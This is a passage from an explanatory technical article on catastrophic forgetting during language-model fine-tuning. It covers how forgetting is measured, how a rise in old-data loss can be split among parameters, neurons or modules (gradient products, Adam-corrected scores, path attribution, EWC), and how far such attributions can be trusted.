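# Locating the parameters responsible for forgetting during fine-tuning: neuron-level attribution and how far it can be trusted

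## What forgetting is and what it means to locate it

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples and for a narrower purpose. It is the usual way to give a language model new knowledge or a new style of answering. Afterwards, the network often does worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is sudden and nearly complete. A network is a long list of numbers, and fine-tuning changes only those numbers. Several methods therefore try to identify which changes caused the forgetting by giving a score to each number or group of numbers. How far one can trust the scores depends first on how one defines "forgetting", "part of the network" and "responsible".

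Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice medical questions fairly well, and a hospital fine-tunes it on several hundred facts about newly approved drugs. The model learns the facts but then misses questions about anatomy and dosage that it used to get right. The drug facts are the new data, and the questions that test the model's earlier abilities are the old data.

### Why training on new data can harm old answers

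A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts a text. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in nats, and the loss on the text is the average over all its tokens. A token that the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, one given a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39, and one given a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

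Each trainable number in the network is a parameter. The gradient of the loss consists of one slope per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope,

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\theta_i$ is parameter number $i$, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many times. (The optimizers in common use, such as Adam, also smooth and rescale the steps.) Nothing in the rule refers to the old data. A step that lowers the loss on the drug facts may raise the loss on the anatomy questions, lower it or leave it alone, and ordinary fine-tuning has no means of noticing which.

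### Two measures of forgetting

The first measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on the old data, in nats per token, when the new parameters replace the old ones. It varies smoothly with the parameters, which makes it convenient to divide among them.

For the second measure, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it. They count flips from wrong to right separately, because learning one fact does not make up for losing another. If the medical model scores 80 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 78 after, it may have lost twelve correct answers and gained ten, but the scores show only the net loss of two.

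Counting flips lets in luck. Two models that guess at random on two-option questions will show "forgetting" on a quarter of them, though neither knew anything. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the flips that guessing alone would produce. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the $k$ options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. If $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after, the expected share of lucky answers that turn wrong is

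$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}).$$

The first factor is the share of questions the model got right by luck, and the second is the share it later gets wrong. For a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, the formula gives 0.067 × 0.30, or 2 percent of the questions. It assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options, which is crude, since a model that has partly learned an answer may rule out two of the four. The same researchers used this measure to compare almost 30 combinations of model and training procedure, and mostly found low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier work on continual learning would suggest.

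The size of a rise in loss does not determine whether an answer flips. Suppose that the medical model gave the right option a probability of 0.90 before fine-tuning and gives it 0.50 now, with the rest spread over three wrong options. The loss on that answer has risen from 0.11 to 0.69 nats, but the answer is still right. On another question, the probability of the right option has fallen from 0.36 to 0.34, while that of a wrong option has risen from 0.34 to 0.36. The loss has risen by less than 0.06 nats, but the answer has flipped. So a score that perfectly divides the rise in loss among units may still identify the wrong units for someone who wants to explain flipped answers. A flip also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge. For instance, some models that had trained further on computer code followed their answer to a plain factual question with a stretch of code,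 which made the answer hard to extract.

### The parts of a transformer

To say where the damage lies, one needs names for the parts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the usual description. An input embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice:

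$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. It consists of several parallel heads, each with query and key matrices that determine which earlier positions it reads from, and value and output matrices that determine what information it moves. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each position separately. At the end, an output embedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

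The two equations leave out normalization, which scales the vector to a standard size before each step and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Interpretability work often omits normalization for simplicity, but the learned numbers are parameters too, and fine-tuning can change them.

The hidden layer of an MLP is wider than the residual stream, and each of its coordinates is a neuron. A neuron's incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights form the vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In many recent models, each neuron also has a second set of incoming weights that acts as a gate and scales the activation.

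A unit is whatever a method scores, and units vary widely in size. For example, Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, 8,192 neurons per layer and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). The counts below come from multiplying these figures.

| Unit | Number in the model | Parameters in each |
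|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 1,235,814,400 | 1 |
| MLP neuron | 131,072 | 6,144 |
| Attention head | 512 | 262,144, plus key and value matrices that four heads share |
| Attention module of one layer | 16 | 10,485,760 |
| MLP module of one layer | 16 | 50,331,648 |

A module is a whole block of the model, such as the MLP of one layer. The MLPs hold about 65 percent of this model's parameters, the embeddings 21 percent and attention 14 percent. The normalization layers have fewer than 70,000 parameters in total. The model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so changing that matrix affects both how the model represents an input token and how likely it is to output that token.

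Large units are few enough to test one at a time, but each combines more functions. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that even a single neuron often responds to many seemingly unrelated inputs. A neuron that helps with anatomy questions may also help with French grammar, and fine-tuning may change some of its 6,144 parameters in ways that improve one and harm the other.

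### "Neuron" in the literature

Researchers do not agree on what a neuron is. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the strict definition, in which a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP. The number of neurons in a model is then its number of layers times the width of its MLPs, or about 2.3 million for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as any single row or column of any of the model's parameter matrices, including those in attention.

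Some work on forgetting uses the word "neuron" even more loosely. Yang and colleagues propose fine-tuning only the units whose updates do not harm old answers. The first version of their preprint, from January 2026, calls the units neurons and explains that it uses "neurons" and "parameters" to mean essentially the same thing. Its central argument sums over every parameter of the model. The second version replaces "neurons" with "parameters" but keeps the headline figure that 50 to 75 percent of them contribute to forgetting.

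The strict sense of "neuron" is needed to distinguish findings about neurons from findings about parameters. Llama 3.2 1B has over 9,000 parameters for every neuron in this sense. A finding that most parameters raise the old loss doesn't establish how many neurons do, because the parameters of one neuron can have opposite effects that partly cancel.

### Three questions about location

Locating forgetting can mean finding the units that the old ability depends on, the units whose changes raised the loss on the old data, or the units that one would have to hold fixed, or restore afterwards, to keep the ability.

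A toy model with three parameters shows how these can differ. Let the score of the right answer be $5a + bc$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal to 1, so that the score is 6, and let the best wrong answer score 5.5. Fine-tuning leaves $a$ unchanged and reduces $b$ and $c$ to 0. The right answer now scores 5, so the model gets the question wrong. The ability depends most on $a$, since setting $a$ to 0 in the original model lowers the score to 1. But fine-tuning did not change $a$, so the forgetting came entirely from $b$ and $c$. Restoring $b$ alone leaves the score at 5, because $c$ is still 0 and so is their product, and the model recovers the right answer only when both are restored.

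An importance score addresses the first question, and we can compute it before any fine-tuning. A forgetting score addresses the second, so it must also account for how fine-tuning changed the unit, and it can be positive or negative. A driving unit ("conflicting" in Yang and colleagues' terms) is one whose change raised the loss on the old data, and a resisting unit ("collaborative") is one whose change lowered it. Only an intervention can settle the third question, either by training again with some units frozen or by restoring their old values after training.

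In a real network the answers differ for further reasons. Changes in some weights may offset the damage done by changes in others, which is known as compensation, and restoring the compensating weights then makes the forgetting worse. If the hospital retrains its model with the driving units frozen, the drug facts have to go into other units, and changes to those units may do damage that did not occur the first time.

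A parameter's importance can also change during training. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) proposes a method that repeatedly re-estimates which parameters matter during fine-tuning, then protects the newly important ones and releases those that no longer matter. In its experiments, this reduced forgetting more consistently than protecting a fixed set. A list of important units made before fine-tuning may therefore become outdated during training.

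Dai and colleagues (2022) used integrated gradients, which adds up a neuron's effect on the output as its activation rises from zero to its actual value, to find "knowledge neurons" that seemed to store particular facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats the procedure with 20 prompts on one layer of 3,072 neurons. Largely the same neurons came up whatever the fact was, and eight of them appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons strongly influenced the answer, but the model did not need them to produce it. The test covered only 20 prompts and one layer, but it is enough to show that a high gradient-based score does not mean the model depends on a neuron.

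### From interference to elastic weight consolidation

French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces the problem to two papers, by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, and then the 17 that include a two. Within five rounds of training on the second set, the network's accuracy on the first had fallen from 100 to 20 percent. After ten rounds it was 1 percent, and after 15 it was zero. Both papers attributed the forgetting to the network storing all its knowledge in a single set of shared weights, which is also what lets such networks generalize.

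Researchers tried almost immediately to identify which parts of the network were responsible for forgetting. In 1990, Kortge wanted a learning rule that would correct only the active units responsible for an error, because correcting the others interferes with older patterns. Researchers also disagreed about how to measure forgetting. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost and found that it was often very quick, although later work found deeper forgetting.

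Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind gave the idea of protecting particular weights its best-known form. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

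Each parameter behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. The spring's stiffness is $F_i$, the parameter's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which one can estimate from squared gradients on the old task. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The method works because the stiffness varies between parameters. When the researchers gave all the springs the same stiffness, a network learning a series of digit-recognition tasks kept more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly. When stiffness was proportional to importance, the network retained the old task and also learned the new one.

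$F_i$ is an importance score, so we can use it to answer the first of the three questions. The penalty also includes the parameter's change, but squares it, so moving an important parameter in either direction counts as harm. This is a fair approximation at a minimum of the old loss, where no small step can lower the loss. But a large language model is seldom at a minimum for one particular set of medical questions, so a step in one direction can raise the old loss while an equal step in the opposite direction lowers it.

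## How a rise in loss is divided among parameters

The old loss is one number for the whole network, but fine-tuning changes nearly all the parameters at once. Dividing the rise in loss among them is simple for one small training step. Over a whole run, the parameters' effects depend on one another, so the division needs a convention.

### The score for one step

Suppose that a training step changes parameter $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$. If nothing else moved, the old loss would change by about its slope in that parameter times $\delta_i$. When all the parameters move together, the first-order Taylor expansion adds these effects up:

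$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial \theta_i}\,\delta_i.$$

The term for parameter $i$ is its one-step forgetting score, measured in nats like the loss. The score is positive for a driving parameter and negative for a resisting one. If the loss on the anatomy questions has a slope of 0.2 with respect to a parameter, and a step on the drug facts raises that parameter by 0.001, the score is 0.2 × 0.001 = +0.0002 nats.

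Plain gradient descent sets $\delta_i$ to minus the learning rate times the slope of the new loss, so the score becomes

$$-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The gradient product is the product of the two slopes. When it is positive, both losses slope the same way, so a step that improves the model on the drug facts also improves it on anatomy. When it is negative, that step makes the model worse on anatomy. A parameter in which the new loss is flat gets a score of zero, however much the old ability depends on it, because the step does not change that parameter.

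In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) add up the gradient products over all parameters and use the sum to predict which old questions a model will forget. They fine-tuned five small language models on questions the models had answered wrongly, then checked whether the models still answered correctly the questions they had previously got right. Among the old questions with a negative sum, they compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9 percent of the first group and 1.4 percent of the second. Only one of the 20 combinations of model and test showed almost no difference (12.6 against 11.1 percent, for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions). The sum is therefore a good guide to which questions are at risk, but the experiment doesn't test how the sum is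 divided among the parameters, because any other division of the same total would have predicted the same questions.

The expansion also leaves out curvature. Its next term is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j,$$

where $H_{ij}$, an entry of the Hessian matrix, is the rate at which the slope in parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. Where $i$ and $j$ differ, the term belongs to a pair of parameters. For a small enough step, the whole expression is negligible, because halving the step divides it by four. Over thousands of steps it can outweigh the first-order part.

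### Adam and the sign of a score

Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or AdamW, and then the gradient product is the wrong formula. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m_i$ of recent gradients and another, $\hat v_i$, of their squares, and makes the change

$$\delta_i = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which is known as weight decay. The Taylor expansion holds whatever produced the change, so the correct score is still the old gradient times the actual $\delta_i$. Yang and colleagues derive this version for momentum, Adam and AdamW, and note that it extends to any optimizer.

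The two formulas can give a parameter scores with different signs. Suppose the running average of a parameter's gradient is −0.20 and the current gradient is +0.10. With Adam's usual weights of 0.9 for the past average and 0.1 for the current gradient, the average becomes −0.17, so Adam raises the parameter, although the current gradient alone would lower it. If raising the parameter increases the old loss, the gradient product is positive, which would make this a resisting parameter, but its actual change increases the old loss, so it is a driving one. Weight decay can also move a parameter whose new-data gradient is zero.

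Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ can flip the sign of the total score even though it preserves the sign of each parameter's score. For example, suppose two parameters have old slopes of 0.6 and −0.9 and new slopes of 1.0 and 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, their scores are −0.6η and +0.09η, so the old loss falls. Adam's first step moves both parameters by about η, regardless of gradient size. The scores are then −0.6η and +0.9η, so the old loss rises.

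Related work on scoring training examples indicates how much accuracy is lost by using the wrong update formula. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) uses a first-order expansion to predict how much each example changes a model's performance during an Adam run. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.9990 when the formula used Adam's real update, and at 0.8434 when it used plain gradient descent instead. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) traces the mismatch to two features of AdamW. Its running averages carry the effect of one step into later steps, and its rescaling makes the update a nonlinear function of the gradient. A correlation of 0.84 may be good enough for ranking examples, but it is less reassuring for labelling parameters as driving or resisting, since the label depends entirely on a sign.

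### Adding up a whole run

A one-step score describes the network at one moment. As fine-tuning continues, the slopes of the old loss change, and a parameter that was harmless at the start may do damage later. Small effects also accumulate. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes collision, in which one or a few updates conflict strongly with an existing prediction, from erosion, in which many weak conflicts add up during training even though each step may look harmless.

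Path attribution handles both by adding up the one-step scores along the route that the parameters take. Let $\theta(t)$ be their values at time $t$, from the start of fine-tuning at $t=0$ to its end at $t=T$. By the chain rule, the old loss changes at each moment at a rate equal to the sum, over parameters, of slope times speed. Integrating this over time, one parameter at a time, gives

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta(T)) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta(0)) = \sum_i A_i, \qquad A_i = \int_0^T \frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

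This equation is exact. Curvature is no longer left out, because the integral uses the slopes at each point on the route. The scores $A_i$ add up to the whole rise in loss, and since they are all in nats, one can also add them over the 6,144 parameters of a neuron or the 50 million of an MLP module.

Real training moves in jumps, so the integral needs an approximation. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, supplied one under the name Loss Change Allocation. They studied ordinary training, and the loss they divided was the loss on the training set. To get forgetting scores from their algorithm, one takes the gradients on the old data while the network trains on the new data. It then runs as follows:

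1. Save the parameters before and after a training step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset at the start, the midpoint and the end of the step, and average the three with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 (Simpson's rule).
3. Multiply each parameter's averaged gradient by its change. This is its allocation for the step.
4. Compare the sum of the allocations with the measured change in loss. If they differ by 0.001 or more, divide the step in half and compute gradients at the quarter points too.
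5. Repeat for every step, and add up each parameter's allocations.

Lan and colleagues trained a ResNet (a convolutional image network) on CIFAR-10 photographs with stochastic gradient descent. When they used only the gradient at the start of each step, the amounts allocated to the parameters added up to almost 13 times the real fall in loss. Simpson's rule, which also uses the gradients at the midpoint and end of the step, reduced the error to 0.03 percent. The first-order method overstated the fall in all nine of their setups, by 75 percent at best and by a factor of more than 40 at worst. They attribute this to the loss mostly curving upwards along the training path. If the old loss curves the same way during fine-tuning, first-order scores would understate forgetting.

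They found that in a typical step, between 50 and 58 percent of the parameters lowered the training loss, depending on the network and optimizer. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the share was 50 to 51 percent. The rest raised the loss, even while the total was falling fast. Most parameters alternated between the two, helping in about half of the steps, so there was no fixed group of useful parameters. In the ResNet, a parameter reversed its direction of movement once every 6.7 steps on average. A few large allocations also contributed much more than a normal distribution would predict. A share slightly above one half is therefore weak evidence of how much good or harm the majority does, which matters for Yang and colleagues' claim that 50 to 75 percent of parameters drive forgetting.

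The method requires several passes over the whole dataset at each training step, and Lan and colleagues applied it only to small image networks. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to a translation transformer by using a fresh random batch at each step instead of the full dataset and averaging the results over 15 steps, which only doubled the training time. On a set of 10,000 sentences, where the exact calculation was feasible, the two versions ranked the network's modules very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.905. This supports using the approximation for whole modules, but the error could be much larger for a single parameter, because its score averages over far less.

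### Two relatives of path attribution

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli had already divided the same integral among parameters, for a different purpose, in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017). Their method, synaptic intelligence, records how much each parameter contributes to lowering the loss while the network learns the old task. It divides this amount by the square of the distance the parameter moved, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. The result sets the strength of a quadratic penalty that keeps the parameter near its old value during the next task, much as in elastic weight consolidation. If the loss is quadratic and the parameters do not interact, this strength is proportional to the curvature in each parameter. Synaptic intelligence produces an importance score, because the calculation is complete before the new data arrive.

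*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) divides a rise in loss among parameters by multiplying the gradient of the data-fitting loss by each parameter's actual change. That change also reflects gradient clipping and any penalty terms in the training objective.

Synaptic intelligence has a known bias under stochastic gradient descent, because the same random batch of examples determines both the gradient and the step. Each score therefore contains the square of a noisy gradient, and squared noise does not average to zero, so a parameter whose true gradient is zero still gets a positive score. Zenke and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are usually too high, and they weaken the penalty to compensate. Forgetting scores should mostly avoid this bias, since the old gradient and the update come from different examples with independent errors. The errors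 would no longer be independent if the old examples were also used in training.

Jin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ROOTS*, include the second-order term. They divide the parameters into a group $P$, such as the neurons of one layer, and the rest, $R$. The group's credit is the extra fall in loss that the best possible step achieves when $P$ may move, compared with the best step when $P$ must stay put:

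$$D = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\left(\alpha_P - \dfrac{C_{PR}}{C_{RR}}\,\alpha_R\right)^2}{C_{PP} - \dfrac{C_{PR}^2}{C_{RR}}}.$$

Here $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_R$ are the squared lengths of the gradient in the two sets of parameters, $C_{PP}$ and $C_{RR}$ are the estimated curvatures along those gradients, and $C_{PR}$ is the interaction between them. If $C_{PR}$ is zero, the credit depends on the group alone. Otherwise it also accounts for how the rest of the network would lengthen or shorten its own step if the group could not move. Jin and colleagues also avoid the squared-noise bias by estimating each factor from a different batch. They use the score to decide which layers of an image network to widen, and have not applied it to forgetting. Applying it to forgetting would require using the old loss and replacing the best possible update with the one fine-tuning actually made.

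### A loss with two parameters

Interactions are the main obstacle to a unique division, and two parameters are enough to show why. Let the old loss be

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12 a^2 + \tfrac12 b^2 + 0.8\,ab,$$

which has its minimum at $a = b = 0$. The model starts there, and fine-tuning moves it to $a = 1$, $b = -0.5$. The old loss rises from zero to 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.4 = 0.225.

The slopes are $a + 0.8b$ in the first parameter and $b + 0.8a$ in the second. Both are zero at the start, so both first-order scores are zero and account for none of the forgetting. Away from a minimum, first-order scores do not vanish like this, but they still omit the part of the rise that comes from curvature.

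Now suppose that the parameters travel in a straight line, so that after a fraction $t$ of the journey they are at $a = t$ and $b = -0.5t$. The slope in $a$ is then $0.6t$, and the slope in $b$ is $0.3t$. The path scores are

$$A_a = \int_0^1 0.6t \cdot 1\,dt = 0.3, \qquad A_b = \int_0^1 0.3t \cdot (-0.5)\,dt = -0.075.$$

They add up to 0.225, as they must. On this route $a$ drives forgetting and $b$ resists it.

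Suppose instead that $a$ moves first, while $b$ is still zero. The loss rises by 0.5, then falls by 0.275 when $b$ moves to −0.5, because $b$ partly offsets the change in $a$. If $b$ moves first, the loss rises by 0.125, then by only 0.1 more when $a$ moves.

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order scores at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line | +0.3 | −0.075 | 0.225 |
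| $a$ moves first | +0.5 | −0.275 | 0.225 |
| $b$ moves first | +0.1 | +0.125 | 0.225 |

So $b$ is a resisting parameter on two of the routes and a driving one on the third, although the start, the end and the loss function are the same each time. In the formula for the loss, the changes in $a$ and $b$ contribute 0.5 and 0.125 by themselves. The remaining −0.4 comes from the product $ab$ and exists only because both moved. The whole −0.4 goes to $b$ if $a$ moves first and to $a$ if $b$ moves first, while the straight line gives half to each. All three divisions are additive, so someone has to choose how to assign the interaction using a criterion other than additivity.

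A detour can shift the scores further still, so two runs that end with identical parameters can have different path scores. Suppose the parameters travel once anticlockwise around a closed loop of area 1, with $a$ on the horizontal axis. They return to where they started and the loss is unchanged, but the score of $a$ has fallen by 0.8 and that of $b$ has risen by 0.8. This matters in practice because the parameters in Lan and colleagues' networks reversed direction every few steps.

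Using the real training route is still a reasonable convention, because it describes what happened in that run. The straight line has the practical advantage of needing only the parameters before and after fine-tuning. Scoring along this line is the parameter version of integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues used to look for knowledge neurons. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the total change in a component by its average gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Another option is to average a parameter's score over every order in which the parameters could move, which gives its Shapley value from game theory. This average equals the straight-line score for a quadratic loss such as this one, but the two generally differ for a neural network.

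### What the scores predict about an intervention

Restoring one parameter at a time in the same example gives yet another set of scores. Setting $a$ back to zero lowers the loss by 0.1, to 0.125, while setting $b$ back to zero raises it by 0.275, to 0.5. These are the scores each parameter receives when it moves last. The two effects add up to −0.175, but restoring both parameters together recovers the full 0.225. Restoring one parameter therefore measures its effect when all the others keep their new values. The straight-line score for $a$ is 0.3, three times the loss recovered by restoring $a$ alone.

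Elastic weight consolidation makes a different error here because it ignores the interaction between $a$ and $b$. If it uses the correct curvature for each parameter, its penalty is 0.5 for $a$ plus 0.125 for $b$. The total, 0.625, is almost three times the actual rise in loss.

In general, the effect of changing one parameter may differ for every combination of changes in the others. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of $n$ components therefore requires $2^n$ interventions. That is four for the toy loss and 65,536 for the 16 MLP modules of Llama 3.2 1B, which is far too many if each test takes a lot of compute. They also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the total, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores. When someone uses such a method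 to predict how a model would respond to local changes, the predictions can be no better than chance. Path attribution along a fixed route has both properties. The theorem does not establish how often such failures occur on networks used in practice.

Lan and colleagues ran into this problem in a ResNet whose first and last layers both had positive totals, meaning that they raised the training loss over the whole of training. Freezing the first layer at its initial values stopped it from raising the loss but brought no overall gain, because the other layers, especially its neighbours, then lowered the loss less. When the researchers froze the last layer, the other layers again lowered the loss less, but not by enough to cancel the benefit, so the final training loss improved. A positive total therefore did not show whether freezing a layer would help.

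In a follow-up experiment, changing how one layer trained also changed the scores of neighboring layers. The researchers suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes elsewhere, so they gave it less momentum, which made its updates rely more on recent gradients. The last layer then began to lower the loss, but the layers next to it began to raise it. A layer's score therefore describes its part in one run and can change when another layer is trained differently.

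### The choice of axes

Dividing a rise in loss among parameters also assumes that parameters are the right units. One could equally divide it among directions, each a fixed combination of changes in many parameters. For the toy loss, a good pair of directions is "both parameters rise together" and "one rises while the other falls". These directions do not interact, and each contributes exactly 0.1125 to the rise on every possible route. But each direction involves $a$ and $b$ equally, so this unique division cannot identify a responsible parameter.

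Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, apply this idea to language models. They find the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at several points during training, then divide the change in loss on each example among those directions, with a second-order correction. In one experiment, they trained a small model to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves produced groups that reflected the position of the digit, and grouping them by the loss along separate directions also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. Directions may therefore match what a model learns better than single parameters do. But someone who wants to freeze or restore part of a model usually needs a list of parameters, and in a real network the directions that remove interactions change during training.

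### How far a first-order model reaches

Path attribution requires gradients on the old data throughout the run. It would be much more convenient to measure them once, at the start, and predict the effect of the whole run from them. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested when this works. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them, on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each test protected 64 facts while the model trained on others with stochastic gradient descent for 40 steps, or 80 in one study.

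For each fact, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. A fact counted as forgotten if its margin dropped below zero at any checkpoint, with checkpoints ten steps apart. To build their first-order model, they nudged the parameters in eight directions during a reference run, replayed the run with the same batches, and measured how much the margins changed. The model predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998.

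Yet five preregistered predictions about forgetting based on this model failed on new data. For example, one change in the direction of random noise should have altered the rate of forgetting by 0.145, but the measured difference was 0.032. The predictions failed because every run moves the parameters outside the region where the model is known to work. In Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers had checked the first-order model for parameter changes of up to 0.08, but forgetting a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4, and the random order of the batches alone shifts the parameters by about 0.77 over 40 steps. More precise measurement inside that region would not help. Su and Zhang prove that two smooth systems can agree there in all their derivatives up to any chosen order and still give entirely different probabilities of forgetting.

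They therefore asked for less: an upper limit on the probability that a fact is forgotten. Let $d$ be the lowest margin during the reference run, less a safety allowance of 0.01. Let $R$ be the most that the margin could shift because the parameters' effects on it change during the run. If $R$ is less than $d$, the probability in the first-order model is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-R)^2}{2\left(V + c\,(d-R)/3\right)}\right),$$

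where $V$ is an estimate, doubled for safety, of the variance that the random batches add to the margin, and $c$ is the largest shift that one step can cause. The bound certifies a fact if this number is below 0.05. All the inputs are available before the runs that it is meant to predict.

The bound held in all 112 conditions tested, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed, mostly with 32 fine-tuning runs. No certified fact was forgotten in any of 34,256 cases, where a case is one fact in one run. But the bound certified only 23.8 percent of the facts that had survived the reference run. A simplified version that sets $R$ to zero certified 81 percent but failed on 34 facts across 14 conditions. For each of those facts, $R$ was at least as large as $d$. The variation in their margins between runs was a median of 14.6 times what the first-order model predicted.

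Su and Zhang noticed this pattern after seeing part of the data, then tested it under 43 new conditions. The full bound also held in all 43. The simplified bound failed on only three facts, each with $R$ at least as large as $d$, so the evidence about where it fails still comes mainly from the earlier data. A large $R$ alone is also a poor predictor of forgetting, since most facts with a large $R$ were not forgotten in any run.

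The bound applies to facts and does not identify the parameters that endanger them, but the result matters for scores that use gradients from the start of a run. No fact with $R$ smaller than $d$ was forgotten. For every forgotten fact, either the effects of the parameters changed a great deal during training or the margin was close to zero at the start. Initial gradients are therefore least reliable for many of the facts whose loss we would want to explain. Forgetting may be even harder to predict in ordinary fine-tuning. Su and Zhang did not test full fine-tuning, and under Adam the effect of a nudge stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

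## Parameters that drive forgetting and parameters that resist it

Gradients measured only at the start of a run go out of date as training proceeds. Yang and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the gradient on the old data at every update, so they need that data throughout training. They use the sign of each parameter's score to classify it as driving or resisting forgetting, then train only the resisting parameters. Their method, Collaborative Parameter Learning (CNL in the first version of their preprint), almost eliminates forgetting on the old questions that supply the gradients. It is less clear that this result shows the driving parameters cause forgetting.

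### Sorting the questions and the parameters

The experiments use Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. Yang and colleagues gave each model questions sampled from four multiple-choice tests: about 1,550 from MMLU, 1,270 from MedQA (medical licensing exams), 1,270 from ARC-C (school science) and 1,100 from CSQA (everyday common sense). The questions a model answered correctly form its mastered set, which serves as the old data. The others form its injection set, which the model trains on for 25 passes. After training, injection questions it gets right count as learned, and mastered questions it gets wrong count as forgotten.

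Parameter $j$ is a driving parameter if its gradient product, $s_j$, is negative, and a resisting one if $s_j$ is positive or zero. For optimizers such as Adam, the label depends on the sign of the corrected product instead. The sum of these products is a good predictor of which questions a model will forget, but the labels depend on how that sum divides among the parameters.

The old questions labeled "mastered" probably include many that the models guessed correctly. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options, as Harmon and colleagues assume, it will guess right about once for every three wrong answers. Qwen2.5 1.5B got 678 MMLU questions wrong, so about 226 of its 877 right answers would be guesses. Llama 3.2 1B got 1,126 wrong, so about 375 of its 429 right answers would be guesses. On ARC-C, Llama answered 316 of 1,270 questions correctly, almost exactly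 what guessing would give. Its counts of forgotten questions are therefore weak evidence that it lost any knowledge.

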